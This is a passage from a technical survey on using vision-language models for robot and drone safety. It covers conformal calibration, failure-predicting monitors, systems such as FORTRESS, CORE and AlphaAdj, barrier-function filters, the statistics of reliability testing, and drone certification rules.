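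A landing system needs this kind of guarantee, which limits missed obstacles. The guarantee still assumes that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms and that nothing in them moves. It also covers only obstacles that fit in a box, which excludes hazards that are part of the floor's surface, such as a thin sheet of water.

A single threshold can also hide poor performance in unusual conditions behind good performance elsewhere. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) simulated a robot on floors with normal and slippery areas and predicted regions meant to contain its next position and speed 90% of the time. With one threshold for the whole floor, the regions did so 100% of the time on normal ground but only 62% to 72% of the time on slippery ground.

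OCULAR sets different thresholds for different conditions. It turns a labelled camera image into a small map of the ground ahead and compresses the map to six numbers. A decision tree uses these numbers, the robot's speed and its command to group past movements with similar prediction errors, and each group gets its own threshold. On slippery ground, the resulting regions contained the true result 91% to 94% of the time. This required no calibration data from the test floor, because the floors used for calibration had similar slippery patches.

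This reduces the need to calibrate in every new place, but the robot must still have crossed ice somewhere before it can recognize the effect of ice elsewhere. Marques and Berenson also assume that the image labels are correct, so an icy path labelled "dry path" would get the wrong threshold. The guarantee covers only one step ahead. The simulated tests used 176,000 to 242,000 recorded movements for each floor, but someone with 50 pictures of unsafe roofs can't split them into many groups, since each group needs at least nine pictures to support even a 10% limit.

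Researchers have also proved that no method can use a finite set of examples to give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual case. A drone can have a guaranteed error rate for roofs of a certain type, but not for the particular roof below it.

### Deciding when to raise an alarm

A runtime monitor can detect signs that a scene is unlike those the system was trained on. Guerin and colleagues describe monitors that check the input image, the activity inside the network or the output. For example, a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary images will often reconstruct an unusual one badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm.

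A monitor that flags unusual scenes can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. A roof painted purple is probably as good for landing as a grey one, while an empty highway looks ordinary but is dangerous to land on. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, therefore train a monitor to predict failure rather than detect unusual scenes. They run the robot's controller in many training environments, record where it fails, and train the monitor to raise an alarm before the failure happens. The robot can then hover or ask a person for help.

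Their guarantee limits the monitor's error rate in new environments of the same kind:

true error ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)].

N is the number of training environments, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and D measures how far training moved the monitor from its starting point. If D is 10 and δ is 1%, the second term is about 9.7 percentage points with 1,000 environments and 3.2 with 10,000.

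Overall error can be misleading when failures are rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm will usually be right. Farid and colleagues also give separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, and let the engineer give missed failures more weight during training. This approach is more useful than a general strangeness score, but it requires a record of failures, which is easy to collect in a simulator but expensive with real drones.

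### FORTRESS

Once an alarm sounds, a drone may have only seconds to find somewhere else to go. FORTRESS, a system by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, does the slow reasoning beforehand. It relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and works as follows:

1. During normal flight, a VLM called Molmo receives the camera image and a description of a fallback, such as empty, flat roofs. It returns points in the image, which software converts to positions in space and stores.
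2. A reasoning model lists ways the drone could get into trouble, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". The researchers call these failure modes.
3. A text embedding model turns each failure mode, and each description of a scene that the robot can handle safely, into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does with images in CATNAV.
4. After an alarm, object detectors list what is near each point on a possible route. The embedding model compares this list with the failure modes, and the system marks places that come too close to one of them as unsafe.
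5. A planner looks for a route to a stored site that avoids those places and all physical obstacles. If it finds none, it tries another site.

On the drone, finding fallback sites took about 5.8 seconds, and listing failure modes took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.3 seconds.

The comparison with a failure mode uses

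distance = 1 − cosine similarity,

where cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. For each failure mode, FORTRESS sets the threshold so that at least a chosen share of the safe descriptions are no closer than the threshold. With 50 safe descriptions and a share of 90%, the threshold is the sixth-smallest distance. The five safe descriptions below it become false alarms.

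Ganai and colleagues call this conformal prediction, but the threshold limits only false alarms. Suppose the threshold for "High Temperature" is 0.30. A roof with smoke and a fire engine might be 0.22 from that failure mode, so the drone would avoid it. A roof with a fragile skylight might be 0.45 from every failure mode, and the drone could land there. The calculation uses no descriptions of unsafe scenes, so the threshold would be the same whether the system caught every hazard or missed them all.

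The limit on false alarms applies to each failure mode separately. With ten modes and a 10% limit for each, up to 100% of safe places could trigger at least one false alarm. The actual rate is much lower if the same safe places trigger false alarms for several modes, or if the engineer sets a stricter limit for each mode.

The researchers tested the check on invented descriptions of scenes for boats and road vehicles, and on objects that a four-legged ANYmal robot detected in a room under construction. They compared it with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe scenes accepted:

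| Method | Boats: balanced accuracy | Road vehicles: balanced accuracy | ANYmal: balanced accuracy | ANYmal: hazards caught | ANYmal: safe scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% | 51% | 82% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% | 89% | 40% |
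| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% | 95% | 80% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% | 70% |

The choice of embedding model made a large difference, and no model was best in every setting. Voyage AI's was excellent for boats but missed 41% of the hazards in the ANYmal test. Qwen2 was the weakest of the three for boats and road vehicles but the best for ANYmal. FORTRESS has the highest balanced accuracy in every column only if the best embedding model for each column is picked after seeing the results. A builder would have to choose a model before the robot encountered hazards, and tests in another setting would be a poor guide.

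Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to missed hazards and rejected safe scenes. On the ANYmal data, o4-mini caught every hazard, while FORTRESS with Qwen2 missed 18%. For a drone that one bad landing would destroy, o4-mini might be the better choice even though it rejected 30% of the safe scenes. It took 2.7 seconds per answer, which is too slow to check every point along a route but fast enough to check one final landing site.

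Listing more failure modes generally helped. With lists of up to 50, the best embedding models reached an AUROC above 0.9 on invented drone scenes, and the longer lists did not sharply increase false alarms. But the check still relies on the names of detected objects, so if the detector labels a skylight "roof", adding failure modes will not reveal the mistake.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed safe routes to roofs more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues adapted two earlier methods for comparison. One flew into dangerous areas because it avoided only physical obstacles, and the other often found no route because it kept well away from every object, even harmless ones. They also flew a real drone with FORTRESS, using motion-capture cameras to track its position. They report how long each step took on these flights but not how often the drone chose an unsafe roof.

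Engineers could use the same distances to limit missed hazards by calibrating a threshold on descriptions of unsafe scenes. Ganai and colleagues avoid this because robots rarely have much data on failures. Written descriptions are easy to produce, but the threshold's reliability would depend on how closely they resemble the hazards the drone meets.

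## Turning a verdict into limits on motion

A verdict that has passed its checks still has to change how the robot moves. Many planners treat a hazard as a penalty to weigh against other penalties. If crossing a puddle carries a penalty of 10 and the detour carries 12, the planner sends the robot through the puddle. A safety filter, which sits between the planner and the motors, is stricter because it alters any command that would take the robot out of a permitted region. The filter runs many times a second, much faster than most VLMs can answer, so the verdict must first be converted into a form the filter can use in its calculations.

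### From words to a map

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe CORE, a system that does this without a map or a list of rules for the particular place. It works as follows:

1. A VLM, Gemma 3 27B, receives the camera image and general instructions on recognising hazards. It writes a short justification and then a set of rules, which the researchers call predicates. ON(floor) marks safe ground, for example, and AROUND(wet floor sign) marks unsafe ground.
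2. A segmentation model, SAM3, finds the named things in the image. ON and NEAR select the pixels of the thing itself, AROUND adds a margin, and BETWEEN fills the gaps in an arrangement such as a row of traffic cones.
3. Software collects the pixels that the safe predicates cover and removes any that an unsafe predicate also covers. All other pixels count as unsafe.
4. Depth measurements turn the pixels into points in space, and the software sorts the points into a grid of 0.2-metre cells seen from above.
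5. For each cell, the software computes

probability of being safe = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points).

6. Cells with a probability of at least 0.5 form the safe region.

A cell with 30 safe points and 10 unsafe ones has a probability of 75%, so the robot may enter it.

If the VLM fails to list a cardboard box, the box is still off limits as long as SAM3 doesn't label it as floor. Failing to list a puddle is more dangerous, because SAM3 may well label the puddle as floor, and ON(floor) then marks it as safe.

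The threshold of 0.5 weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, as assumed earlier, the threshold would have to be 0.99, provided the ratio of points is a good estimate of the probability that the cell is safe. Counting points also makes early mistakes slow to correct. If every look adds the same number of points to a cell and the VLM misses a hazard there in the first four looks, the cell stays in the safe region until the VLM has caught the hazard in five later looks.

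AROUND adds a margin with a fixed width in pixels, so the margin covers less ground as the robot gets closer. If the software applies it once, it adds about 0.6 metres on each side of a sign 7 metres from the simulated camera, but only 0.3 metres when the sign is 3 metres away.

### From a map to a speed limit

CORE enforces the safe region with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In CORE, h is the distance to the nearest edge. The filter requires that

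rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) The robot may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer. Of all the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner asked for, so it doesn't interfere when the robot is far from any edge.

Consider a robot driving straight towards the edge, with α set to 0.5 per second. The inequality then becomes

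approach speed ≤ 0.5 × distance to the edge.

The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away. If it always drives at the limit, the remaining distance shrinks by about 39% every second but never reaches zero. CORE uses an α of 0.25, which halves these speeds.

Now suppose the edge is the start of a sheet of ice that the VLM missed. The map shows ordinary floor there, and its nearest edge ahead is a wall 10 metres away. The filter permits 5 metres per second, which is more than many ground robots can reach, so the robot drives onto the ice at full speed without ever violating the inequality.

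The mathematics therefore guarantees that the robot stays inside the region on the map, but not that the map is right. *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, 2025) states the same condition for a related filter, which guarantees safety given an understanding of the scene and of how risky its parts are.

### Robots that cannot stop at once

Even with a perfect map, the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, criticises researchers who state the theorem for robots in general and then test it on a robot they model as able to stop instantly. Such a robot can always avoid a stationary hazard by standing still, so a successful trial is little evidence that the method would work on a car or a drone.

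Kim shows that a robot with momentum must always be at least its stopping distance from the edge, so its safety depends on friction. In the one-dimensional example, a car approaching at 10 metres per second reaches the speed limit 20 metres from the edge and must then brake at 5 metres per second squared to stay within it. Tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can brake at up to 7.8 metres per second squared. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.08, they can manage only 0.8, so the car slides over the edge even though the filter had the edge's correct position. A filter for a fast vehicle must therefore account for both speed and grip.

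CORE's model assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. That is reasonable for a walking robot with a top speed of 0.35 metres per second, but Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model. Wind can also push a drone off course. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system pushed off course still stays inside a region somewhat larger than the original safe region. The engineer can then make the original region smaller to leave room for gusts.

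Standing still also does not protect a robot from a moving hazard. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot near a loose ceiling fixture, a stack of blocks in the path of a rolling ball, and a row of falling dominoes. A VLM predicts how the objects will move. Software turns these predictions into a region to avoid at each future moment, with a margin from conformal prediction, and a filter allows only commands after which the robot could still brake in time. The robot avoided collisions in 149 of 150 runs, compared with 65 for a filter that had the same braking plan but used only the objects' current positions.

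A robot that stopped and never reached its goal still counted as safe in this test. The conformal margin made little difference, since the system avoided collisions in 148 runs without it. Most of the gain came from predicting the movement. The guarantee covers only objects listed in advance, so it would not cover an unlisted second fixture.

### CORE's guarantee

Ravichandran and colleagues do try to account for hazards that the VLM misses. Their theorem limits the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe region:

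P(robot ever leaves the safe region) ≤ δ.

The theorem depends on an assumption and an estimate. The assumption is that the robot recognises every unsafe region before entering it, so a map update never shows the robot already on unsafe ground. If an update does show this, h becomes negative and the filter sends the robot back towards the edge. With α at 0.25, a robot 0.4 metres inside the unsafe region must move out at 0.1 metres per second or more. This correction may work on wet tiles, but it comes too late if the robot has entered a pond.

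The estimate is a detection-probability function, which gives the chance that one new look detects an unsafe region at a given distance. In a test on 100 images, Gemma 3 27B identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time, but the researchers assume a more cautious 75%. At 0.35 metres per second, the robot takes 11.4 seconds to cover 4 metres, which is enough for three looks if each takes about 3 seconds. If the looks are independent, the chance that all three miss a hazard is 0.25³, or 1.6%. The theorem covers a whole journey instead of a single approach, and its more cautious result is that at least 90% of journeys stay safe.

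The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the looks are independent. The theorem lets engineers reserve part of the permitted risk for scenes in which the VLM cannot detect the hazard. In the main text, the researchers report reserving a third of the risk for this, but their calculation in the appendix reserves none. They acknowledge that this choice is not conservative. If the VLM misses the same quarter of hazards every time, the guarantee falls to 75%.

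Each look also takes longer than the calculation assumes. In the researchers' own measurements, the VLM took 4.4 seconds on average, and segmentation and mapping took another 0.75 seconds. At that rate, only two looks fit into 11.4 seconds, and the chance of missing a hazard in both is 6.3%. The robot would have to slow to about 0.26 metres per second to get the third look.

CORE also discards depth points closer than 3 metres, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the surroundings. It discards points beyond 7 metres because the depth estimates are poor there. CORE can therefore map a hazard straight ahead only while the robot is between 7 and 3 metres from it. If thin ice becomes recognisable only at 2 metres, CORE will not add it to the map in time. Using this design for surfaces would require a second camera or sensor that covers the last 3 metres.

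### How often CORE worked

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the planner's route was safe and the robot had to complete it. In the other half, the planner sent the robot somewhere it should not go: into an area closed off by cones, close to a working forklift or a person, onto floor marked by a wet floor sign, over a kerb or across grass.

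| Method | Safe routes completed | Unsafe routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE given the correct rules in advance (the "oracle") | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules that a language model wrote before the run | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Obstacle avoidance was bound to score zero, because the researchers chose hazards that are not obstacles. The comparison with rules written in advance is more informative. Both methods used the same filter, so nearly all of the improvement from 5 to 28 came from looking at the scene before writing the rules.

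In two of CORE's three failed runs, the VLM did not supply the right rule in time. In one hospital run, it listed a bin and a table and reported no hazards, although a wet floor sign was visible in the picture. The filter could enforce only the rules it received, and it caused none of the failures.

In laboratory tests on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, CORE completed 13 of 15 safe routes and prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones. Obstacle avoidance alone again completed every safe route and prevented none of the unsafe ones. One of CORE's four failures came from an overcautious VLM, and the other three came from things the system misidentified or put in the wrong place on the map. Preventing 13 of 15 is slightly below the guaranteed 90%, but 15 runs are too few to show that the guarantee failed.

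The researchers also used the set of 100 images to compare models and prompts:

| Model and prompt | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, full prompt | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no guidance on when to use each predicate | 90% | 80% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no written justification | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s |
| Gemma 3 12B, full prompt | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
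| Qwen3-VL 30B, full prompt | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B, full prompt | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |

Having the model write a justification first was worth the extra 1.3 seconds. It helped most with safe ground, so omitting it would mainly cause false rejections. The smaller Gemma model was almost twice as fast but missed about a third of the unsafe regions, which would offset much of the benefit of the extra looks.

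A newer model would probably miss fewer hazards, but CORE's closed-loop tests included no unmarked hazards such as black ice or a deep puddle. A VLM can infer a hazard from a sign or a row of cones, but it may not recognize a bare sheet of ice as one.

### Letting the model only add caution

A VLM that draws the safe region can mark dangerous ground as safe. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) gives the VLM a smaller role. In its system, AlphaAdj, geometric sensing finds the obstacles and an ordinary barrier function keeps the robot away from them. The VLM only gives the scene a caution score from 0 to 1, which the software uses to reduce α, the parameter that limits how quickly the robot can approach an obstacle.

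First, the system sets an upper limit on α from geometry and speed alone. The limit lies between 0.20 and 0.60, and it falls as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or drives faster. The system then computes

α = 0.05 + (limit − 0.05) × (1 − caution),

and keeps the result between 0.10 and the limit. The caution value in this formula is the VLM's score after an S-shaped curve has exaggerated differences in the middle of the scale.

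With a limit of 0.40, α is about 0.29 for a cardboard box with a score of 0.357 and about 0.18 for a person with a score of 0.513. At the same distance, the robot may therefore approach the box about 1.6 times as fast as the person.

In a simulation with identical geometry, the robot with the VLM passed an object at 1.14 metres and a person at 1.55 metres, a difference of 0.405 metres. Each of three filters without a VLM gave the person and the object the same clearance. With the VLM, the path around the object was 1.4% longer than with the geometric filter alone. A constant, cautious α gave a person similar clearance but lengthened the path around the object by 5%.

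The extra room also helped when the person moved. The geometric filter led to collisions with people crossing at 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, while AlphaAdj avoided collisions up to 0.85. In a cluttered warehouse where the person suddenly started walking, the robot hit the person in every trial with each of the three filters that lacked a VLM, and never with AlphaAdj. Chen and Chandra found such cases by searching over many timings and speeds, so the results show that extra clearance can prevent a collision, but not how often it would. The test on a physical robot was a demonstration with one person.

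AlphaAdj keeps the VLM out of the fast control loop. The controller issues a command 60 times a second using the latest score, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes an average of 0.158 seconds to return a new one. The model returns scores this quickly partly because the software calculates them from the model's output probabilities instead of waiting for a written answer. It reads the probability that the model gives to each digit from 0 to 9 as the first decimal place of the score, then averages the digits, weighted by those probabilities.

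The small model, Qwen, separates people from objects only weakly, and it gave a hospital bed a higher score than a person. On five matched pairs of pictures, the average gap between person and object scores was 0.14 for Qwen and 0.80 for GPT-5.6. The larger model, GPT-5.6, was too slow for the live system, but it could replace Qwen without any change to the controller once it is fast enough.

Even if the VLM is wrong, AlphaAdj can never be more aggressive than the geometric limit allows. A caution score that is too low removes the extra clearance, and one that is too high causes a detour. The geometric limit protects the robot from walls and boxes. But AlphaAdj, like PIVOT, does not protect it from ice or still water, because these have no barrier for the caution score to strengthen.

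The system also drops any score older than 1.8 seconds and falls back on geometry alone. An interrupted connection therefore makes the robot less cautious around people. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, chose the opposite default. Their system rates each object on four kinds of risk (its motion, height, sharpness and heat) with specialised vision software instead of a VLM. A risk that it has no evidence about gets a default value of 0.25, and the four combine as

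total risk = 1 − (1 − risk 1) × (1 − risk 2) × (1 − risk 3) × (1 − risk 4).

A completely unknown object thus gets a total of 0.68, so the robot keeps well away from it. Lidar points that match nothing in the image also stay on the map as obstacles.

CRA can also add one ground hazard, a hole, to its map. In a simulation with the lidar tilted down by 17 degrees, the system measured a shallow hole in the floor and steered round it. A robot using *Safe-SAGE* (2026), the earlier filter that CRA extends, drove into the hole. This is only one hole, but it shows that a filter can protect a robot from a bad surface if something puts that surface on the map. In *Safe-SAGE*'s tests on a real four-legged robot, the map updated about 15 times a second and the motion planner ran 100 times a second.

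### Taking the rules from a user

A person can also state the rules, which removes the risk that the VLM overlooks a danger the person knows about. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a user can tell the robot to avoid the swimming pool or to move slowly on the carpet. GPT-4o converts each instruction into a form with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. The system then locates the object using segmentation and depth. At every control step, the filter simulates where the planner's command would lead and replaces the command if it would bring the robot too close to breaking a rule.

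Across 110 simulated runs with 22 instructions, the robot followed the rules in 107, compared with 35 for a version that only avoided obstacles. Given vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot never broke them but reached its goal in only 6 of 10 runs. In a separate test, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other 8, which is how a system should handle an unclear rule.

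The simulator gave the robot perfect sensors and position estimates, so these results mostly measure how well the system reads and enforces rules. Feng and colleagues note that a missed object leads to a wrong safe region, as in CORE. If the segmentation misses the pool, the rule about it has no effect, and only the separate lidar map of obstacles still protects the robot. The filter also has no formal guarantee of keeping the robot safe indefinitely, because it looks only a short time ahead and samples commands at random.

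Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single network to judge whether a robot arm's next action would break a stated rule. This avoids separate steps for finding and mapping objects, but loses the guarantees on both motion and perception. When the filter worked from camera images, collisions with a forbidden object fell from 76% to 46% of runs in one task and from 84% to 72% in another. In a version of the first task, the collision rate rose from 26% to 52% with objects not seen in training.

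Another test measured whether VLMs could detect that a rule had been broken, using 250 pictures of violations and 250 of acceptable scenes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy but detected only 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 detected 52.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B classified every picture as acceptable. The task was harder than recognising a flooded road, because a violation could be as small as nudging an object. Even so, a filter that relied on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 or GPT-5.5 would permit nearly half of the violations.

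### Combining the designs

A ground robot could get most of the benefits of these designs by entering only ground that both the geometric software and the VLM accept. The robot would still avoid walls and steps if the VLM missed a hazard, and would lose a route if the VLM reported a hazard that wasn't there. PIVOT gives up this protection so that the robot can cross tall grass.

The builder also has to decide what happens when no valid verdict arrives. *Predictive Semantic Safety* assumes that an object with no valid prediction could be anywhere and triggers an emergency response. For a ground robot, that response can be braking. For a drone with a failing battery, the filter would have to permit only movements that keep an approved landing site within reach, so h would have to include the battery's remaining range.

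## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

Many of the success rates reported so far are based on 10 to 60 runs. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, how much the scenes differed, and how many contained a real hazard.

### What a success rate proves

Suppose a drone lands safely in 20 of 20 runs. A system that really fails 14% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one such test in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore can't rule out failure rates of up to about 14%. After n independent runs without a failure, the limit is

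highest failure rate not ruled out = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It also shows how many runs a claim needs:

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

A test that allows no failures can also reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs, so it is sensible to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

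If some runs fail, the result gives a range for the true success rate. GPT-5 landed safely from 15 of 20 simulated starts, so its true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. SafeLand succeeded in 95% of 60 real flights, which gives a range of 86% to 99%. It never failed to detect a person, but even if people had appeared on all 60 flights, it could miss someone on up to 5% of flights. LaTraNav accepted none of 1,812 impossible routes. This is much stronger evidence, limiting its false acceptance rate to about 0.17%, though only for images like those in its test.

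### Why repeated runs of one scene count for less

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. In the two-roof tests by Ortiz and colleagues, all 20 runs of the whole system in a scene started from the same position. If a model misreads the texture of that roof, it will probably misread it in most of the runs, and if it reads the texture correctly, the other 19 runs add little. A common correction is

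effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where N is the total number of runs and m is the number per scene. The correlation ρ is 0 if the scene makes no difference to the result and 1 if it fully determines it.

GPT-5 nano ranked the roofs correctly in 20% of runs on one scene and 100% on the other. The average is 60%, and each scene differs from it by 0.4, so the variance between scenes is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance of a yes-or-no result with this average is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The ratio of the two, ρ, is about 0.67, which means the 40 runs give about as much information as three independent runs. Two scenes are far too few to estimate ρ well, but the correction is clearly large. The problem is easiest to overlook when a model scores perfectly on both scenes, because those scores give no estimate of ρ.

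PIVOT's 15 correct stops also have this weakness, because they were all at the same three obstacles. If the 15 stops were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the rate of missed obstacles is at most 18%. Counting each obstacle as a single trial raises that limit to 63%.

The city-wide landing test was better designed. Ortiz and colleagues chose the 20 starting points with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. They also kept the settings from the earlier tests, so they could not tune the system to the new locations. The 20 starts are much closer to 20 independent trials, although they were all in one simulated city.

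### Working out false acceptance from precision and recall

Studies of landing sites often report precision and recall but not the share of bad sites that the model accepts. A reader can calculate it if the study gives the share of good sites:

1. good sites accepted = recall × number of good sites
2. all sites accepted = good sites accepted / precision
3. bad sites accepted = all sites accepted − good sites accepted
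4. false acceptance rate = bad sites accepted / number of bad sites.

In the Potsdam test by Hua and colleagues, 57 of every 100 candidate sites were good and 43 bad. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had 77.2% recall and 83.0% precision, so per 100 candidates it accepted 0.772 × 57 = 44 good sites and 44 / 0.83 = 53 sites in all. The other 9 were bad, which is 21% of the 43 bad sites. Claude Opus 4.6, with 50.9% recall and 96.7% precision, accepted only 1 of the 43 bad sites.

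The same calculation for all five models and both cities gives:

| Model | Potsdam: bad sites accepted | Nanjing: bad sites accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 43 (2%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 43 (14%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 9 of 43 (21%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 43 (26%) | 4 of 37 (11%) |
| Grok-4.20 | 13 of 43 (30%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

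Claude was by far the safest in Potsdam but the second worst in Nanjing, while GPT-5.4 went from second worst to best. Someone who chose Claude based on its Potsdam results would have seen its false acceptance rate rise about ninefold in Nanjing.

Hua and colleagues report only percentages, but these all fit whole counts out of 100 sites per city. If each city had 100 sites, Claude's 1 in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and Doubao's 9 in 43 with a true rate of 10% to 36%. Claude's worse result in Nanjing is probably not due to chance, but most of the other differences in the table could be.

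### When good sites are rare

More than half the candidates in both cities were good. Over a dense city centre, perhaps only 10 in 100 would be. If recall and false acceptance stay the same,

precision = recall × g / (recall × g + false acceptance × (1 − g)),

where g is the share of good sites. Doubao would accept 7.7 of the 10 good sites and 18.8 of the 90 bad ones, so its precision would fall from 83% to about 29%. Most of its approved sites would be dangerous. With its Potsdam rates, Claude's precision would fall only to about 71%.

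But the fixed false acceptance rate is an assumption, and another result from the same study suggests it is too pessimistic here. When Hua and colleagues gave Doubao randomly drawn locations in Potsdam, it accepted only 14% of them. At the fixed rate, it would have accepted 21% even if every location had been bad.

The likely reason is that random locations include many easy cases, such as trees and busy streets. The segmentation network removes most of these before the VLM is used, and the bad sites that remain look more like good ones. If 10% of the random locations were good and Doubao accepted 77% of those, it would have accepted about 7% of the bad ones, and its precision would have been about 55%. The researchers labelled only the sites that their software proposed, so the true figure is unknown.

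A false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the mix of bad sites it was measured on. Engineers should measure it on the candidates that reach the VLM, and measure it again if they change the software that proposes those candidates.

### A test plan

Suppose a delivery company wants to show that its drone accepts fewer than 1% of unsafe roofs. It should first define the operating range: the kinds of roof and city, weather, light, height and camera. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format for this. If the range excludes snow, the drone needs a way to detect snow and stop using the VLM's judgments, because the test results will not cover snow.

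The company then needs 299 unsafe roofs with no false acceptances, or 473 with one. Safe roofs don't count towards this number. If 43% of the candidates are unsafe, as in Potsdam, the company has to collect about 700 to get 299 unsafe ones. The roofs should all be different, preferably in cities the engineers never used to choose the prompt, model or threshold.

Random collection will yield few rare hazards. If one candidate in 500 has a thin sheet of water on it, finding 59 such roofs takes about 30,000 candidates. The company could instead flood some flat roofs, lay out fragile panels or place dummies, and test each hazard separately. It can then combine the results using estimates of how common each hazard is:

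overall false acceptance = sum over all hazards of (share of unsafe sites with that hazard × false acceptance rate for it).

If 90% of unsafe sites are cluttered and 10% are water, and the drone accepts 1% of the cluttered sites and 20% of the water sites, it accepts 2.9% of unsafe sites overall. Water then causes more than two-thirds of the false acceptances, even though clutter is nine times as common. A simulator can supply some of the unsafe sites for testing, but only if it reproduces the property that makes the surface dangerous.

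The company should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, and include abstentions in both totals. Suppose the model assesses 300 safe roofs, accepts 210, rejects 30 and abstains on 60. Leaving out the abstentions gives a recall of 210 / 240, or 87.5%, but the drone can use only 210 of the 300 safe roofs, or 70%. Abstaining on an unsafe roof is harmless if the drone can search elsewhere. If the search times out and forces a landing, as in one of the city runs, the test should count that landing. Engineers should also decide before the test which cases they may exclude.

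A new model version needs a new test, even if only the provider has changed something. Running both versions on the same scenes makes the comparison more sensitive, because scenes where they agree cancel out. If they disagree on six hazards and the new version wrongly accepts all six, the chance of a split that one-sided between equally good versions is only 1 in 32. The company should also reserve some places for later tests, because engineers who repeatedly adjust a prompt until it passes the same 299 roofs have effectively made those roofs development data.

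### What the drone rules ask for

Aviation authorities use similar arithmetic. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), guidelines from an international group of aviation authorities, sorts drone operations into six levels called SAILs. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the operator will keep control of the drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the method in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

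In an invented example, a drone has to make an emergency landing once in 1,000 flight hours, 25% of those landings are on unsafe surfaces, and one unsafe landing in 100 kills a bystander. That amounts to 2.5 deaths per million flight hours. To meet the target, fewer than 10% of emergency landings could be unsafe, and showing that would take 29 independent landings, all on safe surfaces. That limit leaves no room for deaths from any other cause, so a real system would have to do better.

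For the lower levels, a manufacturer can support its case with test flights during which nobody loses control of the drone. EASA sets minimum hours for 95% confidence and cites the rule of three. The British version, UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology*, adds a figure for SAIL IV:

| Level | Failure-free flight hours | Loss-of-control rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
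| SAIL I | 30 | 1 in 10 hours |
| SAIL II | 300 | 1 in 100 hours |
| SAIL III | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| SAIL IV (UK only) | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

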